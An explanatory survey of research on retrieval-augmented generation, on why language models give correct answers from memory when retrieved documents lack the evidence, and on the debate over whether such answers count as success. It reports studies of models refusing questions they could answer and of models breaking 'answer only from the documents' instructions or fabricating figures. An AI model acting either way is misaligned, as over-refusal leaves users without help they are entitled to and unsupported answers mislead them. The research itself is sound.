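# Correct Answers from a Language Model's Memory When the Retrieved Evidence Is Insufficient

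## Background: right answers without enough evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for text related to a question and adds what it finds to a language model's input, and the model then writes the answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, call it the dominant approach to grounding language models in outside knowledge. A firm can use RAG to let staff ask questions about its internal files, and a general assistant can use it to answer from web pages newer than its training data.

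The search usually handles passages instead of whole documents. For one of their tests, Banerjee and colleagues cut 609 news articles into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). A separate model converted each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program ranked the passages by how close they were to the question and gave the top 4 to 200 to the answering model as the *retrieved context*. The ranking measures resemblance to the question, so a passage can rank at the top without containing the answer, and when a question needs facts from several places, the search can easily return only some of them.

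A language model also holds facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) calls this store *parametric memory*. A *closed-book answer* is one that the model gives without any documents. Supplying documents does not always improve the answer. Yoran and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. It correctly answered Steve Burton closed-book, but answered incorrectly when given a retrieved passage about an actor whose first name is Jason.

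Conversely, a model can give the right answer even when the retrieved context lacks it. Suppose the question is "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" and the search returns a page that names Steven Spielberg as the director but doesn't give his birthplace. The model correctly answers "Cincinnati". This question is *multi-hop*, meaning that answering it requires joining two or more facts, each called a *hop*. The page supplies the hop from film to director, and the model supplies the hop from director to birthplace, presumably by recalling it. Supplying a missing hop by recall, inference or guessing is called *bridging*. Answering from parametric memory when the context is insufficient is called *memory fallback*.

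Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant how many days of leave the firm gives, and the search returns a page that explains how to request leave but doesn't give the number. If the firm has never published this number, the model's memory cannot contain it, and an answer of "25 days" would at best reflect what employers commonly offer. The useful reply is an *abstention*, a statement that the evidence is not enough. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) records a real failure of this sort. A user asked how much Green Fields Co. raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved context had information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised no funds that month.

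Researchers and builders disagree about the *Jaws* answer. Some count it as a success because the user got the correct answer. Others count it as a failure because the system was supposed to answer from the documents and didn't, and the same habit of answering without enough evidence produces the invented 25 days. A third group takes a middle position and accepts answers from memory as long as the source is stated.

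An answer is *supported*, or *grounded*, when its claims follow from the retrieved context. *Source use* is the separate question of whether the context caused the answer. If the page had given Spielberg's birthplace, "Cincinnati" would be a supported answer even if the model had ignored the page and answered from memory. Most tests cannot measure either support or source use. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a benchmark that scores only the final answer leaves open whether a correct one came from the context or from "priors, surface cues, or chance".

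### A definition of enough

Studying these answers requires a test of whether the context held enough information, and relevance is a poor test. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is supposedly named after. A passage that places room 404 at CERN answers the question. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page, perhaps because of a typo in the address, is relevant but doesn't help answer it.

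The two Google researchers' example illustrates a definition they had developed with Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Sufficient Context*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A benchmark item has a question Q, a context C and a reference answer A. The pair (Q, C) has *sufficient context* exactly when the information in C lets one state some answer A′ that would be plausible for Q. "Plausible" means of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location, though not necessarily the true one. They also say, more loosely, that the context must contain everything necessary for a definitive answer. Context is insufficient if it lacks specialised knowledge that the question requires, or if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

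For multi-hop questions, Joren and colleagues allow a model to combine facts across up to four hops, but not to infer connections that the context lacks. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish that Bob was born there. It would be enough if the context also included the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The *Jaws* page fails this test because nothing on it connects Spielberg to a city.

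When the question is ambiguous, the context must both settle the ambiguity and answer the resulting question. The paper's example is "What country does Bob live in?" with the context "Bob lives in Paris", which could mean Paris in France or Paris in Texas. (The ambiguity seems to be in the context here, though the paper classes it as an ambiguity in the question.) If the context adds that Bob took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. That inference relies on a fact that is not in the context. The definition therefore allows some common knowledge but not "specialised" knowledge, and it does not specify how to tell them apart. Most readers would count the geography of Texas as common knowledge and Spielberg's birthplace as specialised, but this is a judgement call.

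An ambiguous context contains several plausible answers to a question. It is sufficient only if it has enough information to tell which version of the question leads to which answer. For example, if the question is what sport Bob plays, a context saying that Bob from New York plays basketball and Bob from California plays volleyball is sufficient, because the home states distinguish the two Bobs.

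Sufficiency differs from entailment, which holds when one text follows from another. An entailment test takes a known answer A and checks whether "the answer to Q is A" follows from the context C. A sufficiency test is not given an answer and checks whether C supports one. A context that entails the reference answer is therefore sufficient, but a sufficient context may support an answer A′ that differs from A.

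A context can be sufficient even if its answer is wrong. Suppose the retrieved page gave Cleveland as Spielberg's birthplace. The definition would count the page as sufficient because it contains a definitive answer of the right kind, but an entailment test against the reference answer "Cincinnati" would reject it. A model that followed the page would then be wrong on sufficient context. Joren and colleagues found cases like this, where the source and the reference answer conflict. A shared name can have the same effect when the reference answer concerns one person and the context describes another. The definition is usable because it does not require the answer to be correct. A working system has no reference answer to check against, and whether a page is true is a different question from whether it answers what the user asked.

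Although the definition excludes the model's memory, the same paper describes ideal behaviour as answering correctly if the context has enough information "when combined with the model's parametric knowledge", and abstaining otherwise. By that standard, "Cincinnati" is the ideal reply even though the context is insufficient.

### Labelling contexts by machine

To apply the definition to many questions, Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater, a language model that reads a question and its context and labels the context sufficient or insufficient. They checked it against expert labels for 115 question–context pairs from four public sets of factual questions. The experts did not see the reference answers or any model's responses. The researchers deliberately made the set hard by including many insufficient contexts that still mention the person or thing the question asks about. About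 55% of the pairs had sufficient context.

The rater is prompted to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any arithmetic and any assumptions hidden in the original question, then answer each one, and then give a label of 1 or 0. The slides *Sufficient Context* (Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues, 2025) use the example of how many Nobel Peace Prize laureates have been assassinated. The context is a list of laureates about 500,000 characters long. The rater labels it sufficient because one can find Martin Luther King Jr., Anwar El-Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin in it and count them.

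The labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the experts' on 93% of the 115 pairs when its prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without the example. An entailment model that also received the reference answer reached 82.6%. That model's "sufficient" labels were nearly always right, but it missed over a quarter of the sufficient contexts, as expected from a narrower test. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the context scored 80.9%.

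An accuracy of 93% on 115 pairs means eight mistakes, and because the reported precision and recall are equal, about four went each way. So about four of the roughly 53 contexts that the rater called insufficient were actually sufficient. This error is small, but it directly affects the results below. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of fact-checking systems, avoids it by using human annotations instead of a rater. It counts evidence as sufficient when it contains a complete set of the passages that annotators marked.

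### What four models did in 2024

Joren and colleagues then tested four models from 2024 on questions from three benchmarks. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model from Google. FreshQA has 452 usable questions about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages. MuSiQue's multi-hop questions each combine two to four single questions and come with 20 text snippets. HotpotQA's questions are based on Wikipedia, and the researchers retrieved the five best snippets for each question themselves. They sampled 500 questions each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

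They compared contexts cut off at 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. Somewhat more contexts were sufficient at 6,000 tokens than at 2,000, but extending them to 10,000 made almost no difference, so they used 6,000. At that length, the rater found sufficient context for only 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, 44.6% of the MuSiQue questions, and under half of the HotpotQA questions. Another language model compared each answer with the reference and graded it as correct, an abstention, or a hallucination, which in this paper means any wrong answer.

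The table gives the share of correct answers when the context was insufficient, with the share on sufficient context in brackets.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% (89.1%) | 49.5% (83.4%) | 49.4% (67.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% (89.1%) | 61.4% (83.4%) | 59.5% (71.9%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% (73.1%) | 40.4% (74.0%) | 38.3% (66.7%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% (27.5%) | 10.1% (23.3%) | 37.9% (64.1%) |

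Joren and colleagues report that the three large models answer 35–62% of questions correctly when the context is insufficient. The exact figures in their table range from 33.3% to 61.4%.

These answers make up a large part of a model's accuracy score. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), a proposal for when a system should search, assumes that a model cannot answer correctly from incorrect retrievals. The chance of a right answer through retrieval is then the chance that retrieval succeeds times the chance that the model reads the result correctly. If insufficient context counts as failed retrieval, this formula predicts that GPT-4o will answer 0.446 × 0.834, or about 37%, of MuSiQue questions correctly. GPT-4o's correct answers from insufficient contexts add another 0.554 × 0.614, or 34%, which is nearly half of its total of about 71%.

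The percentages depend partly on the grader. Joren and colleagues also checked whether each answer contained the exact reference string, and by that measure the three large models got 20–46% right on insufficient context. String matching is too strict, since it rejects "August 13, 1896" when the reference is "13 August 1896", so the other grader's higher percentages are probably closer to the truth.

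The choice of questions matters more. On the 52 human-labelled pairs with insufficient context, the same three models answered only 10–23% correctly, and Gemma also answered 10% correctly. All four abstained on at least half of these pairs. The set is small, so a single answer changes a score by about two points, but it is deliberately hard and has no rater error. A figure like 62% applies to GPT-4o on MuSiQue, and accuracy would probably be much lower on questions about obscure entities or a company's internal files.

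The prompt told the models to write an answer "using only the provided search results". This is a form of *strict grounding*, in which the assistant may state only what the supplied documents support, so every correct answer that came from memory broke the instruction. But the printed prompt doesn't say what to do when the search results lack the answer, and it requires every reply to end with the words "The answer is:" and an answer. In those cases, a model cannot follow both instructions. A prompt that let the model say that the results lack the answer might well produce fewer answers, both right and wrong.

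### Eight ways to be right

Joren and colleagues read through the responses that were correct on contexts labelled insufficient and sorted them into eight types.

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. A guesser has a 50% chance on a yes/no question, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, and nearly as good a chance on a question with limited choices, such as which of two bands has more members. A guess can also be right because the question is ambiguous. "Who is the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*?" has many possible answers, and the model may happen to pick the cast member the question's author had in mind.

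In other cases the context contains part of the answer, and the model must infer or recall the rest. In one type, the model must connect separate pieces of information. For example, one question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes that title as a video game and separately mentions that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, so the model must infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. In another type, the model must add a missing fact. When asked which role the actress in *Claudine's Return* played on *Married... with Children*, the model gets a list of actresses without their roles on that show. The *Jaws* question is also of this type.

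Another type is questions with too many hops, such as how many cyclists have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. The model must cross-reference lists of events and winners and keep track of the years. The context here seems to contain the information, but the rater may call it insufficient because the definition stops at four hops. Even then, a correct answer can come entirely from the documents.

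The two remaining types are error, where the rater wrongly called the context insufficient or the grader wrongly called the answer correct, and plain recall, where the model learned the answer in training and could have given it without the retrieved context.

The types overlap. If a model can answer the *Jaws* question with no page at all, "Cincinnati" is a case of both partial context and closed-book knowledge. For the employee's question about leave, the model has no memory of the firm's policy and no fragment to connect, so it could be right only by guessing a common number that happens to be the firm's.

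### How much of it is memory

Joren and colleagues give no count for any of the eight types, and they describe the contribution of memory in two different ways. In the main text they call it a natural assumption that the models already had the answers from training, but add that this "only explains part of the story". They report that even without the questions models answer correctly closed-book, the models still give correct answers in many cases. Beside the list of types, however, they write that closed-book success "mostly explains" the 35–62%. Both statements can be true if memory leaves a modest share unexplained, but they do not publish the figure after filtering, so readers cannot check the size of that share.

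Joren and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 48.0% of all HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents, and 59.5% of the questions whose retrieved context was insufficient. If the no-document rate was about the same on that subset, which is a guess, questions the model could answer without documents would account for roughly four fifths of its correct answers there. But a correct answer without documents doesn't have to come from memory. Joren and colleagues note that HotpotQA has many yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so part of the 48.0% is lucky guessing.

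The filter is weak because it removes only what a model was willing to answer closed-book, which is a smaller set than what it could recall. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents, so the filter removes nothing and all of the model's 41.2% remains. That would be strong evidence against memory if the model abstained because it lacked the facts, but it may well have abstained for another reason. FreshQA asks about things that change, so a model with no documents has good reason to decline a question even when its weights hold an answer that is still true. The model abstains far less when given a few web pages, a side effect of added context that Joren and colleagues found in all three large models.

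By contrast, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) removed all the documents from MuSiQue questions, and accuracy dropped to nearly zero for every model tested, at two, three and four hops. Most replied "Unanswerable", so unwillingness to answer may again be part of the reason, and the models included small ones such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Still, the result makes it doubtful that GPT-4o already knew the answers to 61% of the MuSiQue questions with insufficient context. More likely, the snippets gave it most of the chain and it filled in one link from memory. Filling in missing facts from memory also has limits. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 68.7% when a classifier flagged no hop as missing its fact to 8.5% when it flagged four.

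Joren and colleagues present their list as an extension of an earlier hand analysis by Yoran and colleagues, who they say found "a large fraction" of such cases. Yoran and colleagues were more cautious. They used an entailment model to judge whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and for each dataset they examined 25 examples where the model saw little support but retrieval had led to the right answer. In about half, the entailment model was wrong and the text did support the answer. Of the rest, at least a third had a correct answer or correct intermediate steps that the text did not directly entail. That is about four or more in 25, fewer than the entailment model's errors, and they attribute these cases in part to models combining retrieved text with parametric knowledge. Joren and colleagues used a much better rater, so its "insufficient" labels are more trustworthy, but the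 earlier results do not support the phrase "a large fraction".

Recall of the whole answer probably explains most of the effect on HotpotQA, while recall of a single missing hop is more likely the cause on MuSiQue. The published numbers for FreshQA are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Newer models

All four models date from 2024, and several newer generations have replaced them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the analysis on models from 2025 or 2026 with the same questions and rater. A few related results exist, but they do not agree very well.

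Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it groups of Wikipedia pages that contained no relevant page and told it to report when the answer was not there. It gave a false answer 54.3% of the time, and including as many as eight worked examples in the prompt did not significantly improve this. They treat "answer not found" as the only correct output, so the figure may include true answers from memory, which they did not count separately. They acknowledge that they did not test newer, better models such as the Gemini 3 family.

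*IRB* (2026), a method for generating factual benchmarks automatically, comes closest to testing whether recent systems still answer from memory. When retrieval returned the wrong documents, correctness fell sharply, and the frontier models responded mostly by declining to answer more often. Models that had the right information in memory tended to prefer it to the misleading context. These results suggest that models still fall back on memory, though they have become much better at abstaining.

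*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model never fell back on its memory. The model was told to answer only from the context, which was three true passages on unrelated subjects. It abstained in every run and was right 0 times out of 147. With no context, which required a different instruction, the same model was right 83.7% of the time. It also abstained when ordinary retrieval missed the answer. Asked what team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no context and "Not enough information" when the retrieved text didn't name the team.

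Joren and colleagues also told their models to use only the supplied text, but saw the opposite behaviour. The models and the wording of the prompts differ, but the contexts may matter as much. Three off-topic passages are easy to recognise as useless. A page that names Spielberg but omits his birthplace is close to answering the question, and a model can supply the birthplace from memory. Commercial systems vary just as widely. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), they answered from memory on 0% to 98% of the questions that the documents did not cover, depending on the system's policy.

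## The view that a right answer from memory is a success

The case for memory fallback is that a user who asks where the director of *Jaws* was born wants the right city, and "Cincinnati" is just as useful whether the model recalled it or copied it from a page. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gives a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, wherever the answer came from. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so a system should answer whenever q is above 1/2. If mistakes are worse and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ instead of 1, the system should answer when q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.9 when λ is 9. A hospital would choose a higher λ than a trivia app, but neither needs a separate penalty for using memory.

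Answering from memory helps only if models know things that retrieval misses. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, retrieved three Wikipedia passages per question and checked which questions a model could answer with no passages. In the trivia set TriviaQA, retrieval found nothing useful for 11,108 questions, and Llama-2-13B knew the answers to 1,978 of them (18%). In Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, it knew the answers to 105 of 3,605 such questions (3%). So the benefit of memory depends heavily on what people ask.

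Joren and colleagues argue against abstaining whenever a rater calls the context insufficient, which they consider "heavy-handed" because every model they tested answers some of those questions correctly. On MuSiQue, the rule would have discarded nearly half of GPT-4o's correct answers. It would also have prevented errors, which are common on harder questions. On the 52 hand-labelled insufficient contexts, GPT-4o gave 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a net gain under Pham Van and Tran's scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right and 21 wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 5 right and 19 wrong, so both would have scored better by always abstaining. These results support choosing which questions to answer from memory rather than answering all of them.

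Models also refuse questions that they could have answered. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, ten irrelevant documents with each question. It refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, though it refused none of them without documents. Its overall accuracy, which counts proper refusals as correct, fell from 42.7% without documents to 29.0% with them.

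The last premise is that a document is rarely enough by itself. Suppose the firm's page gives the leave allowance only as "the statutory minimum". In Britain that is 28 days for someone who works five days a week, and a helpful colleague would answer "28 days". An assistant limited to the page could only repeat the phrase. Even the definition of sufficient context allows some common knowledge, so a complete ban on outside knowledge is unworkable. One could still forbid specialised facts such as Spielberg's birthplace, but the line between common and specialised knowledge is hard to draw, so a defender of memory can argue that the probability of being right is a better test.

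These premises lead to the ideal that Joren and colleagues describe, which counts the model's memory together with the context and has the model abstain or ask for more information only when the two together are not enough. Sun and colleagues similarly hold that a system should answer a question if either the model's memory or the retrieved passages cover it. When memory covers it, they treat "I don't know" as a bad reply because it is "overly conservative".

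They count a right answer as a success only if the model knew it rather than guessed it, though. When neither source covers the question, they train the model to prefer "I don't know" even over the true answer, because rewarding an unsupported answer might encourage speculation. By this standard, a model that guesses "25 days" fails even if the firm does give 25.

### Choosing when to answer

Joren and colleagues propose *selective generation*, a method that has the model produce an answer and then shows or withholds it based on the model's confidence and whether the context is sufficient.

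To measure how confident an open model such as Gemma is in its answers, the researchers sample 20 answers to each question and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. That many calls would be too expensive for GPT-4o or Gemini, so for those models they use a single prompt to get the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. FLAMe, a smaller Google rating model, labels whether the context is sufficient. Its labels matched the experts' on 87.8% of the 115 hand-labelled pairs. FLAMe can't process a long context at once, so the researchers split it into chunks of 1,600 tokens and label the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is. This probably mislabels some multi-hop questions, since the facts needed to answer them may be in different chunks.

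A logistic regression then combines the signals. Write c for the confidence and s for the sufficiency label, which is 1 or 0. The regression fits weights a and b and a constant k to questions with known answers, and estimates the chance that an answer is not a hallucination as

σ(a·c + b·s + k),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system shows the answer if this estimate reaches a threshold t. Solving for c, it needs a confidence of at least (logit t − k − b·s)/a, where logit is the inverse of σ. If a and b are positive, an insufficient context raises the required confidence by b/a. "Cincinnati" can still pass if the model is sure of it, while a hesitant "25 days" can't.

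Raising t makes the system answer fewer questions and ideally makes the remaining answers more accurate. Joren and colleagues call the share of questions answered *coverage*, and they compared accuracy at each level of coverage with that of a version using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the sufficiency label improved accuracy by over 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest settings and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, it did not improve Gemma's accuracy. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right overall, and the regression set the weight on sufficiency to zero. Overall, they report gains of 2–10% across Gemini, GPT and Gemma. This is a modest improvement over using confidence alone, and it requires a model that is already right reasonably often.

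They also tried training the model itself to abstain, with worse results. They fine-tuned Mistral 3 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, 400 of which had insufficient context and had their answers changed to "I don't know". Abstentions on the test questions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. They note that the training was unstable, so the results may reflect their set-up more than the idea of training a model to abstain.

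Sun and colleagues had more success with labels that take memory into account. They trained models on 10,000 pairs of a better and a worse reply to the same question. In a version of Llama-2-7B already trained on noisy documents, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 64.1%, counting an abstention as correct when neither memory nor the retrieved passages covered the question. The model had never abstained before, and now did so on 65.0% of those questions. However, its accuracy on questions that only memory covered fell from 76.3% to 68.9%. When they repeated the training with labels based only on the retrieved passages, accuracy on these memory-only questions was 43.4%, and overall accuracy was 58.9%. This comparison is good evidence for the success view, because the two versions differ only in whether the training treats memory as a legitimate source.

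### Merging recalled and retrieved knowledge

Selective generation leaves the answer unchanged. Other methods use the model's memory earlier, as a source to compare with the documents. In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes down what it remembers about the question, as a passage like the retrieved ones. The prompt stresses accuracy and allows the model to write nothing if it has no reliable information. With a limit of one passage, the model wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question, so it wrote nothing for about three questions in ten.

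The model then receives all the passages, each labelled as its own memory or as external. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable. The default version does the grouping and answering in a single prompt, so the method costs less than 5% more than ordinary RAG.

Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 54.5% right with no documents, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 61.7% with Astute RAG. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 51.3%, 53.7% and 59.2%. The most relevant result for insufficient context comes from a separate test where every document was unhelpful. Ordinary RAG did more than 50 points worse than Claude alone, while Astute RAG came close to Claude alone. But the score is plain accuracy, which counts a fabrication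 and an abstention the same, so it can't show whether Astute RAG invents more answers.

In one of their examples, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, and its memory supplied a false passage naming Zachary Levi. Several retrieved pages named Jason Lee, the right answer, and the model chose it with a stated confidence of 95%, against 25% for Levi. If the search had returned nothing useful, the model might have had only the false passage.

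*Self-RAG* (2023) fits the success view only in part. It trains a model to generate special tokens that mark when to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the passage supports the text fully, partly or not at all. The model can skip retrieval and write from memory, but once it has a passage, it checks for support. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) favours memory more strongly. Its reinforcement learning method, Knowledgeable-R1, samples answers with and without documents and rewards correct ones. It also rewards the model for keeping a correct no-document answer when documents are present, and reduces the penalty when that answer is wrong. On deliberately misleading documents, the trained model got 37.3% right, compared with 8.1% for ordinary RAG prompting and 25.8% for the model with no documents. Those documents contradict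 the right answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about documents that merely lack it.

Pham Van and Tran's method, from October 2026, assigns explicit probabilities to information from both the model's memory and the retrieved documents. The model writes short notes from memory, once with its most likely wording and five times with random variation, and a note that recurs in more runs counts as better supported. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true. The model then processes the notes with the documents and lists what each source supports, and a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The method gives the best candidate if that probability is above 1/2.

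The operator also sets π, the share of context-supplied answers expected to be right. The classifier's training used π = 0.25, and for answers from the context the system adjusts P by

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25.

An answer with P = 0.5 rises to 0.9 if the operator sets π to 0.75. For a trusted company handbook, the method would therefore favour the documents.

On a benchmark that the two researchers built from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, the method scored 45.3 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The best existing method scored 29.4 and Astute RAG scored 21.7. Removing the notes lowered the method's score by 21.7 points, so much of the score depended on the recalled knowledge. However, half of the benchmark's contexts contain a false fact and only a quarter simply lack the answer, so the overall score is weaker evidence about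 insufficient context than it looks.

### Fabrication and the confidence threshold

The main objection is that the same habit produces both "Cincinnati" and "25 days". A model that fills gaps will also fill them when its memory doesn't contain the answer, and the user can't tell the difference. Partial evidence may make this worse. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports a test on 160 three-hop questions in which the model received one correct intermediate answer. This raised a measure of confident fabrication from 0.613 to 0.656 when the model also had retrieved passages, but lowered it from 0.594 to 0.534 when it didn't. The changes are small, but the condition with passages closely resembles the *Jaws* question, where a page confirms one hop and the model supplies the next.

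Confidence is only a partial guide to whether a recalled answer is right. This weakens the reply from defenders of memory that a confidence threshold can separate the cases, since the model should be sure about Spielberg and unsure about the firm's leave policy. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) measured confidence from the probabilities that a model gave to the words of its recalled answers. Accuracy rose with confidence, but only from 1.0% in the lowest tenth of answers to 24.1% in the highest, so even a threshold that kept only the top tenth would have let through mostly wrong answers. Private facts pose a more basic problem. *RCL* (2026), a method for detecting insufficient context when models write code for a company's private software, assumes that a model can't state reliable confidence about interfaces it has never seen, so it uses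 the structure of the code instead.

The reply also assumes that unhelpful documents don't distort confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that they often do. They measured confidence by how consistent repeated answers were. For a Llama model on English questions, the error in this measure rose from 0.126 with no documents to 0.305 with ten irrelevant ones. In the same test, the error fell when the model stated its confidence in words, so the effect depends on how confidence is measured. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports distortion in the other direction, with weak search results lowering models' confidence in answers that they could have given from memory.

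To check what the model knew from memory, Zhou and colleagues first measured its uncertainty without documents. They then applied the refusal threshold only to questions it seemed not to know. Compared with using a single threshold, this reduced wrongful refusals by the untuned model from 77.0% to 28.2% and raised overall accuracy from 43.7% to 52.3%.

Finally, a threshold has to suit the questions the system will face. Pham Van and Tran's classifier gave probabilities that closely matched how often it was right on the kind of data they trained it on. On a different benchmark, its average estimate was 0.49 for answers that were right 18% of the time. On yes/no questions about housing law, where the Qwen model alone was wrong 60% of the time, their method scored 2.0 and a plain reading of the documents scored 11.4. A firm that wants a threshold for questions about leave would have to fit it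 on questions about its own files, including some that the files don't answer.

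## The view that an unsupported answer fails even when it is right

On the opposing view, "Cincinnati" is a failure because the page doesn't give Spielberg's birthplace. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) defines a grounded response as one that answers correctly using only the information in the documents. It classes answering a question that the documents don't cover as a type of hallucination called *over-responsiveness*, even if the answer is true. Joren and colleagues, by contrast, treat the same answer as ideal behaviour.

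Researchers also disagree about how to train models. Sun and colleagues rewarded remembered answers, while Song and colleagues built about 19,000 pairs of better and worse replies in which the better reply was a refusal whenever the documents were insufficient. They tested LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, on 948 factual questions from the ASQA dataset, of which the documents could answer 610. After training, the model answered 56.4% of the 948, or about 535. It therefore refused at least 75 questions that the documents could answer, which is a drawback of strict training. When Song and colleagues left the refusals out of the training data, the model answered all 948.

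### The agreement with the user

A firm that buys an assistant for its own files usually wants answers from those files. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires describe this as an implicit contract: "answer from my documents or say you cannot". They argue that a system's answers inherit the authority of the documents behind it. An employee who asks the firm's assistant how much leave they get will take the reply as the firm's policy, even if the model supplied the number from memory and it isn't in the handbook. The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, one of the vendors whose products they tested, so they have a commercial interest in what people think buyers want.

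The argument's weak point is that the contract is implicit. Someone who types the *Jaws* question into a general assistant with web search hasn't asked for documents only, and would probably find a refusal annoying. Song and colleagues concede in a footnote that many applications expect the model to use its own knowledge and improve on it with documents, and they limit their study to cases where every claim must come from the documents. So the argument is strong where such a contract exists, but whether one exists has to be established separately.

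Sometimes the developer states the agreement explicitly. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives the model a document and a request, and tells it to answer only from the document, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). The benchmark has 1,719 tasks in fields that include medicine, law and finance, according to a review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). But researchers wrote the instruction, so it is much better evidence of what they think lawyers and doctors need than of what lawyers and doctors want.

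In easy cases, models mostly follow an instruction to answer only from the supplied facts. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models answered questions with a notice that no facts were available. Under that strict instruction, they scored 0.035 on F1, a measure of correctness from 0 to 1, compared with 0.299 on the same questions under a permissive prompt. The strict prompt therefore also suppressed many correct answers that the models could give. But such a notice is much plainer than the half-relevant pages that a real search returns. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Google's system answered nearly every question that its retrieved text didn't cover, even though its prompt told it to decline.

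Other models refuse too often. Given two worked examples with each question, LLaMA-3-8B answered only 14 of the 948 ASQA questions before training. Song and colleagues conclude that prompting is an unreliable way to get grounded answers, because small changes in the prompt can make a model refuse or answer too often.

### Luck

The second argument builds on the objection that the same habit produces both "Cincinnati" and "25 days". Do Rosario and his colleagues distinguish a *factual hallucination*, a wrong answer, from a *grounding violation*, an answer that the documents don't support, whether true or false. They argue that grounding violations produce factual hallucinations whenever the model's memory lacks the fact. On this view, a right answer to a question the documents don't cover is a warning that the model may get the next such question wrong. They acknowledge that this remains a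 hypothesis for private files, because they tested only public facts.

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) built a small test that shows when a correct answer is lucky. The model sees a table of five candidates and must name the one that qualifies, but the table omits a value that could change the answer. The model is told that a missing value is unknown, not false, and that it must not guess. It can make a single tool call that would reveal the value. Bronder completed each table in two ways that the model could not tell apart, so that the same answer was right in one version and wrong in the other.

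In 64 such cases, the open model Qwen3-32B gave 21 firm answers without the missing value, of which 11 were right and 10 wrong. The test's design produces this near-even split, so the split doesn't show how often guesses succeed in practice. In a larger run, Qwen gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 used the tool every time and gave none.

The missing values were arbitrary, so Qwen could only guess them. But when a model gives Spielberg's birthplace correctly every time, "luck" seems the wrong word. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and succeeding by accident, and applies it to a different problem, language models that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. Applied to answers from memory, the distinction favours the defenders of memory, since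 reliable recall looks like competence, though a correct guess would still be luck.

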